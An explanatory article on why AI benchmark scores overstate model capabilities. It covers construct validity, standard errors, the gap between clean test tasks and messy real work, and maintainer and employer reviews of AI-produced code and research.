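# Why AI benchmarks overstate capabilities and saturate, and what that means for tracking progress

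## What a benchmark is and what people infer from its score

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies give the same tasks to different AI models, compare the scores, and repeat this with newer models to follow progress. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that calling a model "state of the art" is almost always a claim about a benchmark.

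People can easily read too much into benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 top an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. But when Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### How a model gets its score

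*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a task and a metric, which together represent the phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

Running a benchmark requires software. Inspect, a free program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a fairly typical design. A dataset pairs each question or task (an "item") with a target answer or grading guidance. A "solver" gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" grades it. The solver can be a single request to the model or a full scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

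GPQA, for example, is a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level science. A program sends the model a question, perhaps about organic chemistry, with four possible answers and an instruction to finish with the letter of its choice. The model writes some reasoning and ends with a letter. A few lines of code extract the letter and compare it with the answer key. A match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, however good the reasoning was. Random guessing would score about 25%.

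Free-form answers need a more flexible scorer. One sample item from the UK AI Security Institute is a very short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, followed by the question of where she will look for it. The target is "pantry", but a model may well reply in a full sentence, so Inspect uses a language model to judge whether the reply agrees with the target.

Coding tasks are usually graded with automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, each based on a real problem report from an open-source software project. The model receives the report and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed the problem. The scaffold lets the model open files, run commands and edit the code over many turns. When the model stops, the testing program applies its changes and runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass,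 along with tests that passed both before and after it and should still pass. The item counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

The benchmark score is normally the average of the item scores, so an easy item counts as much as a hard one. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each item and how those attempts are scored. If a model solves an item half the time, averaging over four attempts gives it about 0.5 for that item. If the rule instead gives full credit when any of the four attempts succeeds, the model's expected credit rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, with no change in the model.

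Other choices can also move the result. Epoch AI divides them into choices about the test's set-up, such as the wording of the prompt, and choices about access to the model, such as which company's servers run it. Its analysis marks scaffolds and model providers as having a high impact, according to the news site The Decoder. Even on an established test like GPQA, the four popular software libraries that Epoch compared use different prompts and different settings for "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Its system was shutting down tasks as soon as they exceeded their allotted resources.

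A benchmark score measures a model in a particular set-up, so scores from different sources may not be comparable. Epoch AI uses the same documented settings for every model in its own evaluations, but it also collects results from outside leaderboards and developers' publications.

### From the score to an ability, and from the ability to what matters

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, separates two inferences that readers of a benchmark score tend to combine. The first is from the score to the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the second is from that ability to whatever the readers care about. For example, a firm that sees a high score on SWE-bench Verified concludes that the model is good at fixing bugs, and then that it would be useful to the firm's engineers.

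Psychologists have long worried about such inferences, because they too test things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or personality. They call these things constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. For AI, Bean and colleagues describe it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

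A school maths exam shows how each step can fail. The step from the mark to mathematical ability can fail because a pupil has seen the questions beforehand or has drilled one type of problem for months. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some AI training to a high school student being taught to the SAT. The questions may also be so wordy that the exam partly tests reading, which gives a weak reader a lower mark than their maths deserves. GSM8K has this problem to some extent, since its creators say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

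A benchmark's questions can also be unrepresentative. AIME, an American school math competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Now suppose the exam is excellent and the pupil really is good at maths. An employer who hires them as a bookkeeper can still be disappointed. The exam sets out each problem completely, whereas a bookkeeper has to find the right invoices, notice that one of them looks wrong and ask somebody about it. The employer was right to infer mathematical ability from the score but wrong to infer from that ability that the pupil could do the job, and better exam questions of the same kind would not make the second inference any safer.

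Researchers can check whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure by comparing results across tests. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to maths benchmarks. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. Similarly, marks on a school maths exam should track marks on other maths exams more closely than marks on history essays. Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI models because, as Lewis notes, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Agreement between two maths benchmarks is therefore fairly weak evidence that they measure maths in particular.

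Benchmark designers often don't show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for construct validity. Among those that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which matters when people infer from a score how useful a model will be in practice. The exact percentages deserve some caution, though only a very large error would make them reassuring. Two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, and the review could have missed benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

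### The sampling error of a score

Even a well-designed exam has an element of luck, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different mark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of possible items. What one wants to know is the model's average over the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between that average and the score on the items drawn. For items marked right or wrong it is

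SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. A model that scores 90% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 86% to 94%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

The hardest benchmarks tend to be small because experts have to write and check every item, and this makes their scores less precise. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the size of FrontierMath as about 300 problems and AIME as 15. A model that solves 12 of the 15 AIME problems scores 80%, with a standard error of more than 10 percentage points.

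The formula also becomes unreliable when n is small. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model scores 100%, the formula gives an error of zero, which cannot be right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% for a model that gets 20 out of 20.

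Related items make a benchmark score less precise. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was about three times as large. Asking the model each question several times reduces the standard error, but it can't remove the part that comes from the choice of items. In one of Miller's examples, a second attempt at every item cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

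Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The standard error covers only the noise. If a model has seen the answers, or if the items are all of one convenient type, adding more items with the same flaw shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias. The standard error also assumes that items are drawn at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used random sampling for even some of their items. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

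### Ranking models, stating what they can do, and measuring how fast they improve

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the score is used. Ranking models is the least demanding use. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. Lewis argues that such conclusions can still be drawn when score, ability and purpose are only loosely related, as long as they tend to rise together. The conclusions become less likely to be true as the relationship loosens, and two pupils with the same mark may still differ a good deal in how well they keep books.

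Ranking two models requires a gap between their scores that is larger than the noise. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 93% on the same 200 items. If the results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because models tend to find the same items hard and much of the noise then cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points, but the benchmark would still need roughly 340 items for a 3-point lead to pass the usual 95% test.

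Showing what a model can do takes more evidence than ranking it against other models. A pupil who scores 90% on an exam did better than one who scores 80%, but we can't conclude that the pupil can do a bookkeeper's sums unless we know how the exam questions compare with those sums. Similarly, a benchmark needs items that represent the whole range of the work and an outside reference point, such as people's results on the same tasks (a human baseline). About a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with humans. It also matters whether "can" means occasionally or reliably. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and others in which repeated trials showed that the models were able to do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try. Occasional success may be enough to matter to someone worried about misuse, while an employer needs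 the model to succeed nearly every time.

Measuring how fast models improve is the most demanding use of a benchmark score because it depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as hot" makes sense.

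A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, since 20% is exactly double 10%, but Lewis argues that it is roughly ordinal as a measure of ability. We wouldn't say that a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Claims that AI progress is "accelerating" or "slowing down" have the same problem, because they compare the sizes of different improvements.

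A pupil might learn fractions in the first year and calculus in the second. On an exam with six fraction problems and four calculus problems, the pupil's score would go from 0% to 60% to 100%, and progress would seem to slow down. With two fraction problems and eight calculus problems, it would go from 0% to 20% to 100%, and progress would seem to speed up. The pupil learned the same things in both cases, so the apparent change in pace comes from the examiner's choice of problems.

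The value of a given gain also depends on the purpose. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot the last fraction of a percent may be what matters, while for scientific breakthroughs any success rate above zero could be transformative. Some measurements avoid this problem because they capture almost exactly what we want to know. For example, if we want to know running speed, someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter.

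Some questions about the pace of progress can be answered using scores that only rank models. For example, if a benchmark and its set-up stay the same, one can measure how many months passed between the first model to reach 50% and the first to reach 90%. This does not show how far apart the two models were in ability.

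## How benchmark tasks differ from real work

A model can have the ability that a benchmark measures and still do worse than expected at real work, because goals are often unclear, some of the necessary information is missing and mistakes can have serious consequences. Benchmark designers remove most of these difficulties when they turn a job into a test item.

### What each step removes

Suppose an online shop is replacing its customer database, and an engineer has to move the old records into the new system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a test task that resembles a cleaned-up version of this job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, in which the model has to write a script that converts data into a new format and work out the conversion rules from example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes.

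The real job might start with a manager saying "get our customers into the new system before the sale". The engineer has to work out whether "customers" includes people who have closed their accounts or asked the shop to delete their data. A benchmark designer has to settle such questions in writing before the model sees the task, because otherwise two sensible people could produce different results and the scoring program would fail one of them.

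Benchmark designers also have to supply the context a task requires or write tasks that don't require it. In a real shop, perhaps only one person knows that status code 7 means a wholesale customer. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Having this information can save a lot of time. Contractors who worked on issues from METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Three AI models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. There were only five issues, but the result suggests that these models were more like skilled outsiders than experienced colleagues.

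Even fairly realistic tests leave out this kind of context. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model worked on real issues from open-source projects. The researchers read every issue and judged that none required private knowledge. These projects hold all their discussions in public, whereas a company's engineers also rely on emails and conversations. METR also installed the necessary software in advance, so the model could start work immediately.

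Customers keep placing orders and changing their addresses while the shop's engineer works, but in the benchmark version the files stay the same until the model changes them. Freezing the environment is especially important for tasks that would otherwise use the live web. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (2024) points out that a research task's correct answer, best approach and difficulty can all change quickly as new information appears online. A model tested in June might face an easier task than one tested in January.

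Benchmark tasks also rarely involve other people. In real work, marketing may want to keep a field that the lawyers want to delete, and the engineer has to get them to agree. None of METR's 2025 tasks involved cooperating or competing with people or with other AI agents.

Mistakes also have fewer consequences in a test. If the engineer overwrites the real records, the shop may lose thousands of addresses. If a model does this in a test, the evaluator can throw away the copy and start again. Very few of METR's tasks penalized a single mistake, partly because harsher tasks would have made human completion times more expensive to collect. A model that works by trial and error therefore loses little in the test, although the shop could not let it work that way on live data.

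The last step is to add an automatic check. The shop may need weeks of customer complaints to learn how well the move went, but a program can compare a script's output with the correct output in seconds. Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring limits the form of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

### Why designers clean up tasks

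Benchmark tasks differ from real work in large part because realistic tasks take so much of people's time to design and grade. METR's 2025 study used 104 tasks that take people a minute or more, and ran each model about eight times on each, for roughly 830 attempts per model. An expert who spent half an hour grading each attempt would need more than 400 hours per model. METR had already used more than 2,500 hours of people's time to measure how long its tasks take. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* adds that designers often have to solve a realistic task, or get most of the way, to find out how hard it is.

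Clean tasks are also repeatable. Researchers can give the same files to a model released this year and one released three years ago, and any difference in the results comes from the models or the scaffolds. Perez-Cruz, of the Bank for International Settlements, observes that well-defined problems with clear metrics make it easier to compare models consistently.

A fair benchmark task also needs sufficient instructions. METR confirmed this for its tasks by having people complete each one at least once. Without a check like that, a model might fail only because it could not guess what the designer wanted, whereas an engineer at work could ask.

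Benchmark designers have good reasons to prefer tasks that a program can score, but this preference gives such tasks a larger share of benchmarks than of real work. SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, contains only issues that its creators judged to be well specified and automatically checkable. An engineer's week might include moving a database, talking to an unhappy customer and deciding which product to stop supporting. The database move can become a benchmark item fairly easily, but designers tend to leave out the conversation and the decision because they are much harder to score with a program.

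### Training favours the same tasks

AI developers often train their models on checkable tasks as well. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. Training then makes the behaviour that earned rewards more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, so it works best when a computer can judge success quickly and accurately.

Programming tasks with automatic tests are ideal for reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and maths. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. A developer might have to wait a year to find out whether the model had chosen well, and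 even then experts might disagree.

Tasks with clear goals and automatic checks are the easiest to turn into benchmark items and also the easiest to train on. Even if developers never looked at a benchmark, their models would improve most readily on these tasks, and benchmark scores could rise faster than the models' usefulness for other tasks.

The size of this effect is unclear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled some reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming tasks. By August, progress on METR's tasks was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The length of task that models could complete half the time, measured by how long people take, had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically.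 Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, so the extra training may have helped on checkable tasks, but it did not speed up progress on them as much as those arguments suggested. Kwa and colleagues also thought such training might explain the faster growth since 2024 and could turn out to be a one-off boost.

### METR's messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much messiness matters. They rated METR's longer tasks on 16 factors that they expected to make real work systematically harder than their tests and to affect how well AI agents do. The factors include:

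- whether the situation is novel
- whether the task comes from a real-world setting
- whether it requires the efficient use of a limited resource
- whether the environment changes by itself
- whether the task involves real-time coordination
- whether a single mistake can be costly

A task got one point for each factor present, so scores could range from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

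To separate messiness from length, the paper predicted the success rate on each task from the time it takes people, then compared the prediction with the models' actual success rate. Success was about 8.1% lower for each extra point of messiness, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. The paper defines the shortfall in one place as a proportion of the predicted rate and in another as a simple difference, so the size of the effect is ambiguous. It would be large under either definition, as four extra points of messiness would reduce a predicted rate of 50% to about 34% under the first and about 18% under the second.

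In the models' transcripts, too, agents still seemed to struggle when they had no clear feedback on how they were doing or had to look for information that nobody had given them.

Models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into two groups by messiness and found that, on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points from January 2023 onwards. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

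This is evidence that messiness lowers success without slowing progress, but it covers a narrow range of tasks and only about two years of models. No task scored above 8 for messiness, so the comparison was between very clean tasks and moderately clean ones. Models might improve equally fast on tasks that score 2 and 6 but more slowly on tasks that score 12. Kwa and colleagues say that the differences between their tasks and real ones cast doubt on whether the rapid improvement will carry over to real work.

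In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. He says this should arguably have been the headline result, because those tasks are more like real software engineering. That seems a fair point about how capable the models were. Even that figure may overstate how well they would have done on very messy work, since the messier half included nothing like writing a research paper.

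Witkin also disputes that METR's trend would be right even if its absolute numbers were wrong. Many of the tasks or their solutions were public, which may have helped models on some tasks much more than on others. The human times may also be unevenly distorted, because engineers who know the subject might finish METR's long tasks far faster than its contractors did but couldn't save much time on very short ones. Correcting the human times would make the growth in task length look slower. This distortion matters less for the comparison between cleaner and messier tasks, which uses success rates and needs human times mainly to group tasks by length.

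### METR's judgment tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update reporting that models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update moved further from the usual clean tasks and evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development.

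One task was to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own line of work. METR's researchers scored the designs without an answer key, because none exists for this kind of work. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring and anticipate how a model might score well without having the ability being tested.

According to Newsroom America, METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. But the same article quotes METR as calling newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't explain what the bar was. The two statements could both be true if an evaluation could pass the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. In that case, the models' skill at designing evaluations would have improved noticeably in a year but still been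 of little practical value to METR.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. LMCA has more than a thousand arguments about subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and ratings of them. Researchers can use the ratings in place of an answer key to test a model's judgment without settling the philosophical questions.

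This kind of test also needs some cleaning, because people disagree about the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs about which they felt strongly confident. Even on these pairs, a human researcher would agree with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

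With only 92 pairs, the standard error of Fable 5's score is about 5 percentage points, so the model was probably worse than the researchers, but it is less clear how much better it was than a coin toss. The test also leaves out proposals that experts disagree about. These may include some of the decisions where good judgment is most valuable, but nobody knows how to grade them.

### Worse at messy tasks, or slower to improve?

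Benjamin Todd thinks that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify (*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, 2026). Readers might conclude from these results that AI is improving only at tasks a machine can check, but in his view that confuses being worse at something with not improving quickly.

Suppose models are two years behind on messy tasks and improve at the same speed on messy and clean ones. In two years they will be as good at messy tasks as they are at clean tasks today. If they improve only half as fast on messy tasks, it will take four years, and the gap will widen in the meantime. Low scores from a single point in time are consistent with both cases, so researchers need to test models released at different times on the same messy tasks to tell which is true.

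Todd also disputes the claim that reinforcement learning works only on checkable tasks. On this view, tasks vary in how easy they are to check, and the standard training methods still work when checking is difficult but take longer. Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to others. For instance, a model that learns to notice its own errors while programming might make fewer errors in a business plan. Todd accepts that progress may be slower than average in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but still expects it to be fast.

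METR's messiness ratings and later tests of judgment, in which models did worse than people, provide fairly strong evidence that models are worse at messy tasks. The evidence about how fast they improve at these tasks is weaker. METR found similar trends, which supports Todd, but that finding is from 2025 and the tasks were still quite clean. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar shows that models can improve at a judgment task within a year. But two points on a scale with no units can't show whether models improved as fast as they did at coding.

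Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some evidence against Todd's view that models are behind but improving at the same speed. Naam compares the length of research tasks that models complete in practice inside OpenAI with the length predicted by extrapolating from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length is 33 times the real one. A constant ratio would fit Todd's view, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

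That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers four months at one company, and its benchmark side is estimated rather than measured directly. The tasks employees give models may also become harder as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it was. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

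## What happens when AI output is judged as finished work

When no program can score a piece of work, evaluators can show it to the people who would use it or pay for it. These people usually want more than an automatic check covers. In the online shop's database move, a script might convert every example file correctly and still be useless to the engineer, because it would take a week to run on the full database or because nobody else on the team understood it well enough to fix it.

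An automatic check covers only the requirements its author thought of and could express in code. Someone who needs the work can reject it for any reason, including one that occurs to them only when they see it. The check is therefore usually easier to pass, although a badly written one can also reject good work.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is convenient for measuring the difference because the same code can be judged both ways. In an open-source project, a programmer proposes a change by submitting a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. They may have to work with the code for years, so they care whether other people can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it comes with documentation and tests.

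In a 2025 experiment, METR compared automated tests with human review of code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. METR ran those programmers' tests, which the model had not seen, and 38% of the model's attempts passed. METR's researchers then read 15 attempts, each on a different issue, and found none good enough to merge without further work.

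Four of those 15 attempts passed every test. One of the four still got the core of the task wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The model had done much of the work, but someone still had to find these problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole job.

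This was a small test, and METR's researchers reviewed the code themselves instead of asking the projects' maintainers. They also didn't review human-written code the same way, so we can't tell how often they would have rejected it.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with both problems. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

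As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate any author could expect from the same reviewers, so it divided the models' rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that nearly 60% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment. According to METR, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after the adjustment.

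The 68% control rate is uncertain because it comes from 47 human patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. If the true rate were 55%, near the bottom of the 95% interval, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points instead of 24. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the control rate too high. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing patches had in the 2025 experiment, and this could make the measured gap too small. The size of the gap is uncertain, but these problems seem very unlikely to account for all of it.

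The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, and others solved it but broke something else. Many worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

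The tests could also have been too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can have this problem because they were written to confirm one particular change. But among the 31 failed patches that METR's maintainers reviewed, covering 27 issues, they found a valid solution to only one issue. On these projects, the tests passed unacceptable code far more often than they rejected valid code.

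METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model got one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a pull request after the maintainers comment on it, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study provides only weak evidence about whether the gap is widening. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

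### Epoch's Automation Reports

Maintainers judge small changes to existing code, while Epoch AI has tested models on larger and less tidy pieces of its own staff's work. This testing began in early 2026 with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave some of his regular tasks to the best AI agents of the time. The agents failed every task, although Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

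Epoch expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

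Each task has a rubric listing requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. Graders mark the output by hand, and the score is the percentage of requirements met. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues call this a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. A person would have to check all of it to find and fix the mistakes.

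The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against taking 65% to mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how much damage a single unmet requirement can do. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. Its write-up could have met most of a rubric's requirements and still misled anyone who relied on it.

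Average scores can rise for a long time before anyone can hand a task over to a model, partly because finished work has to meet every requirement. Suppose a rubric has ten requirements, and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it meets all ten 14% of the time, at 95% it does so 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that a model could gain 17 points on a rubric with little practical effect and then become much more useful with the next 13.

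Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. More open-ended design was still too hard for the model. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, it included too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple chart.

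In the second round, published on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Hong reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

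People who followed only standard benchmarks would not have expected so large a difference between the two leading models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. The opposite mismatch had appeared in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index but was no better at Epoch's work.

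### Freelance projects and office documents

Two larger benchmarks from autumn 2025 also compare AI output with professional work, but their results seem contradictory. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects at launch. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model's work was at least as good as an expert's in 47% of tasks.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or an average of at least 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000, or about $600 each. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished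 product. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations in nine large American industries, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write. Experts compare an AI's output with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. In the first comparison, which covered 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of the time and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*.

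Both benchmarks count a tie with the professional as a success, so the AI has to meet a similar standard. The models were also fairly similar, and GPT-5 itself scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work they test.

GDPval tasks mainly call for documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. A language model can produce these largely by writing text and code, which it does well. Many Remote Labor Index projects instead involve 3D models, architecture, video or audio. For example, one client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, including an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. For such work, the agent has to operate specialist software, look closely at the result and keep several files consistent.

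Longer projects also offer more chances to fail. For example, a ring designer who sends beautiful pictures but a broken 3D file hasn't finished the job. In the index's first round, about 46% of failures were due to poor quality and another 36% to incomplete or malformed deliverables.

Noisy grading may also have raised the GDPval scores. Human graders agreed on which work was better only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast. If graders make independent mistakes at the same rate, each one identifies the better work about 82% of the time. A model that was truly better on 20% of tasks would then win about 31% of comparisons. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it implies that a model that was never better would still win 18% of the time, while GPT-4o won or drew only 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks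 up to humans*. Graders presumably agree more often when one piece of work is obviously bad.

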